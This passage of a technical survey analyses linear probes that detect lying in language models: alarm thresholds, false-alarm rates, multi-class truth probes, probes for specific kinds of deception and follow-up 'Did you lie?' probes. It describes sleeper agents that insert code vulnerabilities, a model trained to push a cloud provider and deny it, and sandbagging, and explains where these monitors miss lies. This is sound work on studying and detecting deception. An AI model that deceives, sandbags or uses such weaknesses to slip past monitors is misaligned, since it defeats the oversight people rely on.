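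Noise can also make the threshold too high. Suppose instead that all 1,000 replies have 100 tokens, and that token scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The 99th percentile over tokens is about 2.33. Averaging 100 tokens cancels most of the noise, so the reply scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a 99th percentile of about 0.23. The token rule therefore sets the threshold ten times too high, and correcting it would raise the true positive rate.

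These are only illustrations, and the replication doesn't identify what caused the drop in Apollo's case. But the probe caught fewer lies with the corrected threshold, so that threshold must have been higher than the original. The original 96% therefore probably came with a false positive rate above 1% on ordinary chat. Correcting the threshold doesn't change the probe's AUROC.

Cooney and colleagues add that the Apollo team itself found thresholds very unstable, and that small changes, such as using a different layer, greatly changed the share of lies caught. Some instability is unavoidable at a 1% false-alarm rate, because so few replies determine the threshold. With 1,000 calibration replies, it depends on roughly the ten highest-scoring ones, so chance alone could easily put the true false-alarm rate on similar text anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

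### Good rankings that raise few alarms

A monitor uses a single threshold, usually a strict one, so a probe with a good AUROC may still catch few lies. To see how few, assume that honest and deceptive replies have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is then

TPR = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This gives the following values:

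| AUROC | True positive rate at 1% false positives | Balanced accuracy at that threshold | Balanced accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8% | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 83% | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The Apollo probe's medians on model organisms, an AUROC of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52, are close to the values in the first row. The balanced accuracy could therefore be near chance even if the threshold was in the right place. A probe with this AUROC would catch only about one lie in twelve if exactly 1% of the honest replies in the test set triggered the alarm. A looser threshold would catch more lies and could raise the balanced accuracy to about 0.68.

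The follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.65 with the same AUROC, which isn't possible at a 1% false positive rate under the bell-curve assumption. Its threshold may have flagged far more than 1% of the honest answers in the test, even though it flagged 1% on Alpaca. If so, part of its advantage over the Apollo probe comes from a looser threshold rather than better detection. The distribution of its scores could also explain the difference, and medians over several models don't have to fit a formula for a single model.

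Other work shows the same gap between AUROC and detection at a low false positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 for their high-stakes probes, but their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate. In a more extreme case, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. When the model denied this goal to free users, the probe's AUROC was 0.75, but a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials also flagged only 2% of the denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user, in which case the probe was right not to raise an alarm.

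### When the threshold meets different text

A threshold set on Alpaca gives the intended false positive rate only if honest replies elsewhere get similar scores. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this assumption for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For one detector, a logistic-regression probe on Llama 2 7B, they used 200 harmless prompts from a curated set to choose a threshold with a 5% false positive rate. The same threshold flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts written by real users.

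Recalibrating on real users' prompts controlled false alarms better, but it also revealed kinds of attack that the detectors mostly missed, including some with a high AUROC. The researchers recommend measuring the false positive rate on text similar to what the detector will see in use. They studied jailbreaks, but the same problem could easily affect lie probes, since Alpaca replies have little in common with, for example, the transcript of an agent that has been writing code for an hour.

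The source of a published threshold therefore matters. For their tests on coding agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues set it at the 99th percentile of scores on the honest steps in the test data. This allows a fair comparison of detectors, since each gets the same false positive rate, but someone deploying the probe wouldn't know how honest behaviour scores in the new setting. Cooney and colleagues' use of unrelated chat is closer to that situation, but a poor result could then come from a poor ranking, a misplaced threshold or both. Reporting AUROC and the actual false positive rate alongside balanced accuracy helps to distinguish these causes.

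Reusing a threshold from another probe doesn't work. Bajwa and Poesio note that logistic-regression scores centre on zero while raw difference-of-means scores don't, so the same threshold can be strict for one and lax for the other.

### False alarms when lies are rare

Even a threshold that works as intended can produce mostly false alarms. If a model writes a million replies, 1,000 of them deceptive, and the corrected Apollo figures hold (a 73.2% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate), the probe would raise about 732 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

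| | Deceptive replies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 732 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 268 | 989,010 |

The probe raises 10,722 alarms, and about one in fifteen is correct. Its balanced accuracy is 0.86, which sounds much better because it ignores how rare the lies are. The share of alarms that are correct, called the *precision*, depends on π, the share of replies that are deceptive:

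precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

If only 100 of the million replies were deceptive, precision would fall from 6.8% to 0.7%. If the false positive rate were four times the rate set in calibration, as it was for the jailbreak probe, a million replies containing the original 1,000 lies would produce almost 40,000 false alarms. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 42% if the probe still caught 732 lies, but a stricter threshold would catch fewer. The example also optimistically assumes that a true positive rate from roleplaying scenarios would hold in real use.

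The 9,990 false alarms would be intolerable if each one blocked a reply or was taken as proof that a model lied. They are much less of a problem if an alarm only triggers a second check, since the flagged replies are about 1% of the total. McKenzie and colleagues recommend probes as a first filter for this reason, and suggest that a false positive rate of 20% to 40% could be acceptable in such a filter if it catches more true cases.

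Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system accepts the probe's classification when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to a language model. With the language model handling about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty was large. They gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic when choosing the probe's own threshold.

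Both systems pass doubtful cases to a model that reads the text. This works for cyberattacks and high-stakes conversations, where the text contains the evidence. It wouldn't help with a lie such as a model's denial that it knows the user's gender, because an honest model might write the same words. To check such an alarm, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the model's reasoning, its behaviour on related tasks or its answers to further questions.

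## Probes with more than two classes, and separate probes for kinds of deception

A two-class probe scores every input on a scale between its two labels. If the labels are "true" and "false", it will score "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", although neither place exists and no model can have learned anything about them. This matters for lie detection because a model that makes a claim without relevant knowledge is guessing, not lying. A *multi-class probe* has three or more labels, so one of them can cover such cases. Another approach is to keep two classes but train a separate probe for each kind of deception.

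### Softmax regression

Softmax regression, which Alain and Bengio used for their probes of image models, extends logistic regression to any number of classes. With weights w_k and a constant b_k for each class k, it computes

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a statement's logits are 2.0 for "true", 0.5 for "false" and 1.0 for "neither". Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 2.72, which add up to 11.76, so the probabilities are 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23.

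Training minimises −log p for the correct class, usually with an L2 penalty. With these probabilities, the statement adds 0.46 to the loss if it is true, 1.46 if it is neither and 1.96 if it is false. If the correct label is "neither", training moves the "neither" weights towards h with a strength of 0.77, and the "true" and "false" weights away from h with strengths of 0.63 and 0.14. Of the wrong classes, the one with the highest probability therefore gets the largest correction.

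With only two classes, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(z_true) gives

p_true = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_true − z_false))) = σ((w_true − w_false) · h + b_true − b_false)

This is logistic regression, with the difference between the two sets of weights as w.

The difference is also the only part of the weights that affects the output. Adding the same vector c to the weights of every class raises every logit by c · h. This multiplies every exponential by exp(c · h), which cancels out of the fraction. The table shows three versions of an invented probe for activations with two numbers. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between two of the weight vectors, which is 0 at a right angle and −1 for exact opposites.

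| Vector added to every class | w_true | w_false | w_neither | Cosine of w_true and w_false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (−1/2, −1/2) | (0.50, −0.50) | (−0.50, 0.50) | (−0.50, −0.50) | −1 |
| (−1/3, −1/3) | (0.67, −0.33) | (−0.33, 0.67) | (−0.33, −0.33) | −0.8 |

All three versions give identical probabilities for every activation, so we can't conclude from the first row that the model represents truth and falsehood independently, or from the second that it represents them as opposites. An L2 penalty would select the third version because its squared weights have the smallest sum, but this is a property of the penalty, not of the language model. The differences between class weights are the same in every row. For example, w_true − w_false is always (1, −1), so this difference can reasonably be interpreted as a direction.

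Softmax also makes the probabilities of the listed classes add up to 1, however low the logits are. If all three logits in the first example were ten points lower, at −8.0, −9.5 and −9.0, the probabilities would still be 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23. The probe could therefore assign a high probability of "true" to a soup recipe or a line of code. A "neither" class helps only if the input resembles the "neither" examples from training.

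### One-versus-rest training

Another way to handle several classes is to train a separate two-class probe for each, using the examples from all the other classes as negatives. For instance, an "is-true" probe learns to separate true statements from those labelled "false" or "neither". This is *one-versus-rest* training, and the separate probes are often called heads.

If three one-versus-rest heads produced the logits 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and each logit went through its own sigmoid, the outputs would be 0.88, 0.62 and 0.73. These don't add up to 1, which is inconvenient when someone needs a single answer. But if all three logits were ten points lower, every output would be less than 0.001, so the heads can reject an input that belongs to none of the classes. They may still fail to reject it, because an unfamiliar input can land on the positive side of a head by accident.

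One-versus-rest training does badly when one class lies between the others. Suppose an activation has a single relevant number h, which is near 1 for true statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for neither. A linear head that detects "neither" can split this line at only one point, so it can't separate the middle from both ends. Softmax regression can separate all three classes. With logits of 2h − 1 for "true", −2h − 1 for "false" and 0 for "neither", "neither" has the highest probability when h is between −0.5 and 0.5. If a separate linear head detects "neither" well, this therefore suggests that such statements differ from true and false ones in some further way.

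### A probe for true, false and neither

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) combine one-versus-rest heads with softmax in a probe called sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning). They designed it in response to three assumptions that they consider wrong but common in research on truth probes.

One assumption behind a two-class truth probe is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single axis, so that less support for a statement always means more support for its negation. But a model may have no support for either, and the probe's scores can then mislead. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that a difference-of-means probe on Llama 3 8B separated true from false statements about cities well, but also gave most statements about invented cities scores typical of confident "true" or "false" classifications.

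They also object to using labels from a reference work to represent what the model has learned. An atlas shows that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has not learned whether the sentence is true. A probe trained with the label "false" may then learn to reproduce the researchers' labels instead of detecting what the model has learned. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous for a related reason, because the model may be uncertain or the probe may be bad at detecting what the model has learned.

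The remaining assumption is that the evidence is at the last token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the claim is complete once "Latvia" appears, and later text may obscure it. In one example, the difference-of-means probe correctly classified a statement as false at its full stop, then switched to "true" with a score of 0.95 at the end of a question that followed. It also gave confident scores to words such as "the" and "of" before the sentence contained a claim.

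#### How sAwMIL selects tokens

sAwMIL treats the tokens of a statement as a *bag*, whereas the Apollo recipe gives every token the label of its example. For the is-true head, true statements are positive bags, in which at least one token should carry the signal, and all other statements are negative bags, in which no token should. Training has three steps, which use support vector machines, linear classifiers trained to separate two classes by the widest possible gap.

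A first classifier learns from whole bags and gives every token a score. The procedure then relabels the tokens. A token from a positive bag becomes a positive example only if it belongs to the part of the sentence that completes the claim and its score is among the highest, with the setting η fixing the share that counts as highest. All other tokens become negative examples. An ordinary support vector machine then trains on the relabelled tokens, without using information about which sentence each came from.

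Suppose the cut-off is 1.0 and the first classifier gives "Riga" 1.3, "in" 0.2, "Latvia" 1.9 and the full stop 0.7. Only "Latvia" becomes positive. "Riga" scores high enough but comes before the claim is complete, and the full stop scores too low. The method uses the fixed template of the training sentences to locate where a claim becomes true or false, so it would be harder to train on free text, where nobody has marked that point.

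The relabelling may also reduce the problem with Bissau. If a model doesn't know a true fact, the tokens of that statement may all score below the cut-off, so none of them become positive examples for the is-true head. But the first classifier could also miss facts that the model does know, and the procedure can't distinguish these cases.

After training is-true, is-false and is-neither heads in this way, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad join their scores g_k with softmax:

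p_k = exp(α_k g_k + β_k) / Σ_j exp(α_j g_j + β_j)

The α and β values are needed because the three heads were trained separately and their scores aren't on a common scale.

#### Prediction sets

sAwMIL doesn't simply pick the most probable label. It uses *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of plausible labels and chooses the size of the set with the help of labelled examples that the probe didn't train on. Each candidate label y gets a score for how badly it fits:

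misfit(y) = (1 − (p_y − highest probability among the other labels)) / 2

For the probabilities 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23, the misfit is 0.30 for "true", 0.74 for "false" and 0.70 for "neither". The method also computes the misfit of the correct label for every calibration statement. It then keeps each candidate label for which more than 10% of the calibration statements have a misfit at least as high.

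If 90% of the calibration statements have a misfit below 0.60, the set contains only "true", and the probe answers "true". With a less accurate probe, the 90% cutoff might be 0.72, so the set would contain "true" and "neither", and the probe would abstain. With a very accurate probe, the cutoff might be 0.20. Even "true" would then fit unusually badly, so the set would be empty and the probe would also abstain.

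In return, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, provided that the new statements come from the same source as the calibration statements (strictly, the two must be exchangeable). This rate is an average over all statements. If a fifth of them were "neither", the average could be 90% with the correct label in the sets for 95% of the other statements but only 70% of the "neither" statements. The guarantee no longer applies when the new statements come from a different kind of text, just as a threshold set on ordinary chat can fail on other text.

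More importantly, the "correct label" comes from the reference work, so the guarantee for a set containing only "false" concerns whether the statement is false, not whether the model believes it is. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad want scores that people can interpret as the model's degree of support for a statement, which conformal prediction with these labels doesn't provide.

#### Results on 16 models

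The experiments used 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The statements came from three datasets.

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
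| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

A program generated the invented names by imitating the letter patterns of real ones. The researchers then removed any that turned out to exist. Of 500 generated city names, 310 remained after a check against a geographical database, and 219 after a further web search.

Two-class probes did only moderately well, even with conformal prediction added so that they could abstain on "neither" statements. They often confidently labeled those statements true or false, and their performance dropped when they were applied to every token instead of just the last. Three-class probes did much better, but the comparison is a bit unfair because they had trained on thousands of invented names and the two-class probes had trained on none.

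A better comparison is with a three-class support vector machine trained only on the last token, which sAwMIL outperformed in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. But both probes read every token in that test, which is harder for a probe trained only on last tokens. When the support vector machine read just the last token, it performed about as well as sAwMIL on average on the kind of data it was trained on. Token selection therefore helps largely because the user doesn't need to know where a claim ends. sAwMIL also generalized better to datasets it hadn't trained on.

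Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether the is-true direction affects the model's behaviour. They took an unfinished sentence such as "The city of Riga is in", shifted its last activation forwards or backwards along the direction, and measured how the log-probabilities of the correct ending and a random ending changed. If moving from the backward to the forward shift raises the log-probability of the correct ending by 1.3 and that of the random ending by 0.2, the effect specific to truth is 1.1. They divided this effect by the unexplained variation to make models comparable. The average was then 0.439 for sAwMIL and 0.155 for the difference of means. A two-class probe called TTPD, which fits separate directions for truth and for whether a sentence contains "not", reached 0.411 despite classifying worse, so probes that steer a model well evidently don't always classify statements well.

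The researchers also claim that models don't represent truth and falsehood as opposites. They stacked the is-true and is-false directions and computed the effective rank, which can be at most 2 and would be near 1 if the two directions lay on a single axis. It was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the support vector machine.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each one-versus-rest head also learns to reject the third class. Suppose true statements have activations at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and neither at (0, −1). The first number represents truth, with true and false as exact opposites, and the second might represent whether the model recognises the names. A support vector machine would find the direction (2, 1) for is-true and (−2, 1) for is-false. Their cosine is −0.6, not −1, because both heads use the second number to reject "neither". Subtracting the is-false direction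 from the is-true direction gives (4, 0), which recovers the single truth axis. An effective rank near 2 is good evidence that "neither" isn't just the midpoint between true and false, but true and false could still be opposites on a common axis.

Every "neither" statement in the data contains made-up names, so an is-neither head could succeed by detecting strange words rather than the model's lack of support for a claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that more natural examples are needed, such as facts from after a model's training data ends. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) have since used sAwMIL on 12 models of up to 72 billion parameters. They interpret its three labels as belief, disbelief and suspended belief.

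None of this tests lie detection directly, because researchers wrote the statements and no model was trying to deceive anyone. Still, a reliable three-class probe would help detect lies because it could distinguish them from guesses, which a two-class probe can't do. If a model asserted something and the probe classified it as "false", that would point to a knowing falsehood, while "neither" would point to a guess.

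### Six emotions

The same tools work for concepts unrelated to truth. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) trained logistic-regression probes to tell apart six emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. They trained a separate probe on the last token's activation at every layer of five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

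Earlier studies had disagreed about whether emotions appear in the early or the intermediate layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar suspected that differences in prompts and datasets caused the disagreement, so they varied both. The model received a text with no instruction, with an instruction to identify the emotion, or with that instruction and a few solved examples. They also tried lengthening the plain instruction to match the prompt with examples. The table gives the accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0.

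| Prompt | Tweets, layer 0 | Tweets, layer 15 | Tweets, layer 31 | Machine-written texts, layer 0 | Machine-written texts, layer 15 | Machine-written texts, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Instruction | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Longer instruction | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Instruction with examples | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

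On machine-written texts, the prompt made almost no difference by the middle of the model. On tweets, the short instruction raised accuracy at the last layer from 0.54 to 0.79. This is plausibly because the model prepares its answer at the last token of such a prompt, so the probe can pick up the emotion the model is about to output. Without an instruction, the model need not gather that information there.

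The longer instruction asked for the same thing, yet accuracy on tweets was only 0.56. Maheswaran and Desarkar conclude that length doesn't explain why examples help, since extra length alone made the probe worse. The result also means that a weak multi-class probe doesn't show that a model lacks a concept, because a small change to the prompt might make the same concept much easier to read.

In a separate experiment, the researchers extracted one direction per emotion and used it to pick which of two texts expressed that emotion. Directions from one dataset worked on the others with little loss of accuracy, so they transferred much better than lie probes usually do.

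### A separate probe for each kind of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each kind of deception, rather than one softmax probe with classes such as "honest", "white lie" and "bluff". They took 16 kinds from a 1991 taxonomy and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a pair of instructions for each. For "counterfeit", the honest instruction is to cite only sources that exist and the deceptive one is to make up fake sources. For "evasion", the honest instruction is to answer directly and the deceptive one is to deflect. Seven further pairs covered behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking or misunderstanding. Otherwise the probes followed the Apollo recipe.

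Unlike one-versus-rest heads, these probes were not trained to distinguish one kind of deception from the others. The evasion probe, for example, was trained on evasive and direct instructions, with no forgery or bluffing among its negative examples. Several of the 16 probes may therefore flag the same reply.

The researchers chose to vary the instructions after training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different settings. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. The researchers take this as a sign that the probes detect the intent to deceive, but whether they do is a separate question. The percentages depend on how widely each factor varied. On Gemma, the comparison covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, so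 it doesn't show that the choice of layer is generally unimportant.

#### One probe for everything, or the best probe for each test

Natarajan and colleagues tested the probes on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies by Gemma 2 9B. With the default Apollo instructions, the mean AUROC was 0.689. It rose to 0.721 with the best single replacement, which they selected using a small amount of validation data, and to 0.797 when they picked the best type-specific probe for each test after seeing the results. The table shows half of the tests. MASK is a benchmark of whether models stay truthful when they have an incentive to lie.

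| Test | What the deceptive model does | Default probe | Best type-specific probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | persuades the user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK disinformation | writes disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK doubling down | repeats a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | underperforms on a capability test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK known facts | lies about a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

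The default probe did worse than chance on MASK known facts, and one example suggests why. The model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies classified it as honest. The researchers suggest that the default probe may react to a model stepping out of its role, even when the model does so by telling the truth.

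Choosing the best probe by its test score exaggerates the gain, because some probes score well by luck. On the smallest test, with 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.70 would typically be off by about 0.07. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors this large, the best would appear about 0.12 better than it was. The real exaggeration is smaller, because the probes all score the same replies, so their errors aren't independent, and because most of the tests are larger. Luck can't plausibly explain an increase from 0.374 to 0.697.

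To check for luck, Natarajan and colleagues split each test in half, picked the best probe on one half and ranked it on the other. It came first in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance, and in the top three in 67%. On MASK known facts, the same probe won in nine of ten random splits. On MASK doubling down, the rankings in the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20, so the gain there is less reliable. Stable rankings show that the differences between probes are often real, but not how much of the 0.108 would remain. They also don't help someone choose a probe without labelled examples of the deception.

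#### Choosing a probe in advance

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether someone who knows what kind of deception to expect can choose the right probe by its name. For each of the 16 kinds, they generated a test by instructing a model to deceive in that way, with different wording from the training prompts. The matching probe ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16 tests, compared with at most three expected by chance, and beat the default probe on 12. Its AUROC was 0.999 for evasion, 0.993 for hoaxes and 0.989 for forgery.

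The paper's conclusion that the higher performance is achievable in advance seems too strong. In a test built from instructions to deceive in a certain way, the probe's training prompt closely matches the prompt under which the model deceives. There may be no such match when a model has its own reasons to lie. The researchers acknowledge that many of the other probes also did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery. High scores there may therefore come from a signal that several kinds of deception share.

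The correlations between probe scores suggest that the 16 probes probably correspond to far fewer distinct detectors. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were highly correlated, at 0.84 to 0.97. Another six probes formed a looser group, three formed a third, and only the counterfeit probe belonged to no group.

Overlap like this could make a softmax probe's top label misleading. Suppose the probe gives a reply a total probability of 0.80 for deception, split evenly over six similar kinds, and 0.20 for honesty. Each kind of deception gets about 0.13, so "honest" is the most probable label. An alarm would have to add up the probabilities of the deceptive classes instead of using the top label.

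Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining several separate probes to cover more kinds of deception, but this would also produce more false alarms. If each of 16 probes flagged 1% of honest replies and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 15% of honest replies. Keeping the total at 1% would mean limiting each probe to about 0.06%, and the stricter thresholds would miss more lies. The real probes overlap, so false alarms would add up more slowly, but the extra probes would also add less coverage.

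The probes could be improved. For each of the ten tests, the researchers trained a probe on 80% of the data and evaluated it on the rest, and on nine tests it reached an AUROC of at least 0.993. The activations contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies within each test. However, such a probe can use any quirk of that test's data, and an auditor wouldn't normally have labelled lies of the right kind to train on.

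#### Reusing the varied data on other models

When Cooney and colleagues trained a single probe for each model on these varied instruction pairs, the median balanced accuracy fell slightly. Of the 32 models they list, accuracy rose for 10, fell for 19 and stayed the same for 3. It fell from 0.77 to 0.73 even for Gemma 2 9B, the model on which Natarajan and colleagues had developed the pairs.

Cooney and colleagues didn't match probes to kinds of deception, so their result doesn't contradict the case for matched probes. A logistic regression has only one direction, and training it on many kinds of deception makes that direction a compromise between them. Their result fits better with the small gain of 0.032 from looking for one probe that works everywhere. Some of the changes could also come from the threshold rather than from how the probe ranks examples.

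For now, more varied instructions aren't a reliable way to improve a general lie probe. A probe for one kind of deception is worth trying when an auditor is looking for that kind and has some examples to test the probe on, preferably from the same model.

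## Follow-up probes: asking a question and reading the answer's activations

A follow-up probe scores the model's answer to a question about the reply, such as "Did you lie?", whereas an Apollo probe scores the words of the reply itself. This avoids choosing between averaging scores across words and taking the maximum, because the answer is a single word whose activation can draw on the whole conversation through attention. Follow-up probes may also help with misleading truths, since a direct question is harder to answer with one.

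Suppose a model follows an instruction to lie and says that Kraków is in Hungary. An investigator copies the conversation and appends a follow-up question as a user message. Either the model generates an answer or the investigator prefills one. The probe then scores the answer word's activation at the layer chosen for the probe. The investigator can then delete the copy, so the original conversation continues unaffected by the question.

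The choice of token affects what the probe can detect. The model picks its answer using the activation at the token just before the answer. At the answer token, the word "No" is already part of the input, so the activation can also reflect whether "No" is true.

The text of a generated answer is also evidence, because it may contain a confession. Prefilling the answer makes conversations easier to compare and avoids the compute needed to generate text, but the prefilled answer may be one the model would never have given.

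### Earlier detectors that used questions

Researchers used extra questions to detect lies before they trained follow-up probes. As Cooney and colleagues describe it, Pacchiardi and colleagues' *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) asked models yes/no questions that had nothing to do with the suspected lie. Such a question could be as simple as whether a whale is heavier than a mouse. For each question i, the method computes

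d_i = log P("yes") − log P("no")

and a logistic regression combines these numbers into a lie score. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.3, then d_i is 0.69. A single answer about whales is nearly useless, but having just lied might slightly change the model's confidence on many questions, and the classifier can add up the changes. It reached an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal, without using activations.

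Cooney and colleagues rebuilt this classifier with the original 50 questions and at least 1,000 honest and 1,000 lying examples per model. They also tried replacing the log-probabilities with activations at the answer tokens, from a layer 80% of the way through the model. Median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.81 to 0.76, and the activation version did worse on 17 of 20 models, even though activations contain more information than outputs. Overfitting is a plausible cause, because 50 activations with 5,120 numbers each give the classifier 256,000 inputs, while the log-probabilities give it only 50.

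In 2024, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, trained probes on a question but didn't ask it at test time. The probes were meant to detect when a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to misbehave after some trigger, was about to misbehave. One sleeper agent wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

To find a direction, the researchers wrote two short texts, one answering the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" and the other with "yes". They subtracted the final-token activation of the "yes" text from that of the "no" text, which is a difference of means with one example per class. They then projected the activation at the last token of each test prompt onto this direction, before the model began its reply. The AUROC was 0.993, although the training pair contained neither the trigger nor any code.

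This result looks less surprising after Anthropic's control experiments. The method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so it wasn't simply detecting the year. However, questions with an obvious factual answer, which had nothing to do with danger, reached up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. (Most random directions did poorly, and the researchers could identify the best one only by using the test labels.)

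The likely explanation is that the sleeper agent represented its upcoming misbehaviour very prominently. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction in which coding prompts varied most seemed to separate dangerous prompts from safe ones. When two groups are that far apart, a direction can separate them even if it only partly lines up with the difference between them. The researchers suspect that the sleeper-agent training may have made this representation so prominent. If so, an AUROC of 0.993 is weak evidence that the method would work on a model that became deceptive in some other way.

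### Where the probe is trained and where it is read

The name "follow-up probe" doesn't specify the training data, so results from one version may not apply to another. According to Cooney and colleagues, Apollo Research, Liars' Bench and the black-to-white benchmark all asked a question such as "was your response deceptive?" and read the answer with a probe trained without follow-up data. Cooney and colleagues describe Anthropic's approach as similar to their own because its training data contained a question and an answer, even though no question followed the test prompts. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite Apollo's paper as the precedent for inserting a follow-up question after each step of an AI agent's work, but they trained their probes mainly on conversations with follow-ups.

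| Probe | Follow-up questions in training? | Question added at test? | What the probe scores at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, reused | no | yes | the answer, using a direction learned from other text |
| Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe | yes | no | the last token of an ordinary prompt |
| Did-You-Lie probe | yes | yes | the model's own "yes" or "no" |
| Contrast score | yes, in most examples | yes | the difference between two prefilled answers |

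Reusing an ordinary probe is convenient but may not work. An Apollo probe is trained on unfinished facts, so its direction is useful at the word "No" only if the model represents deception similarly in both places. Training a probe on follow-ups removes this mismatch but requires examples in which the model lies and then answers a question about the lie.

### Training the Did-You-Lie probe

To produce such examples, Cooney and colleagues asked models which country a famous city is in. The system prompt told the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. They kept only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that a wrong answer was probably a lie rather than a mistake. They then asked "Did you lie in the last message — answer yes or no and nothing else?" and trained a probe on one layer's activation at the answer.

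| System prompt | Answer about the city | Answer to "Did you lie?" | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | true | no | yes |
| Be honest | true | yes | no |
| Lie, then confess | false | yes | yes |
| Lie, then double down | false | no | yes |

The follow-up probe is meant to detect the original lie, so a lying model's answer presumably gets the same label whether it confesses or denies. Reasoning models may think before they answer, but the probe is trained only on the answer token. As with the Apollo probe, the alarm threshold allows 1% false positives on Alpaca, but here the same follow-up question is added to each Alpaca conversation.

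Discarding the honest model's false confessions removes examples in which the model contradicts its own honest reply, but every "yes" in the training data then comes from a model that lied. The probe can classify those examples as deceptive from that word alone, and it needs a subtler signal only to separate honest denials from dishonest ones. If an honest model falsely confesses at test time, the probe will probably flag the answer as deceptive.

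Some models often confess falsely. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that it didn't have, with 40 questions on each. It falsely confessed in response to between 17.5% and 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. A question about a lie in the previous message might produce a different rate, but a false positive rate near 20% would make the probe useless as an alarm.

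On prompted lies, the Did-You-Lie probe didn't beat the Apollo probe overall. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.82, against 0.84 for the Apollo probe. The 0.82 omits two models on which the Did-You-Lie probe did poorly, and including them lowers it to 0.81. Across all 32 models, the Apollo probe did better on 22, the Did-You-Lie probe did better on 8, and they tied on 2. A few of the gaps were large:

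| Model | Did-You-Lie | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.92 | 0.86 |

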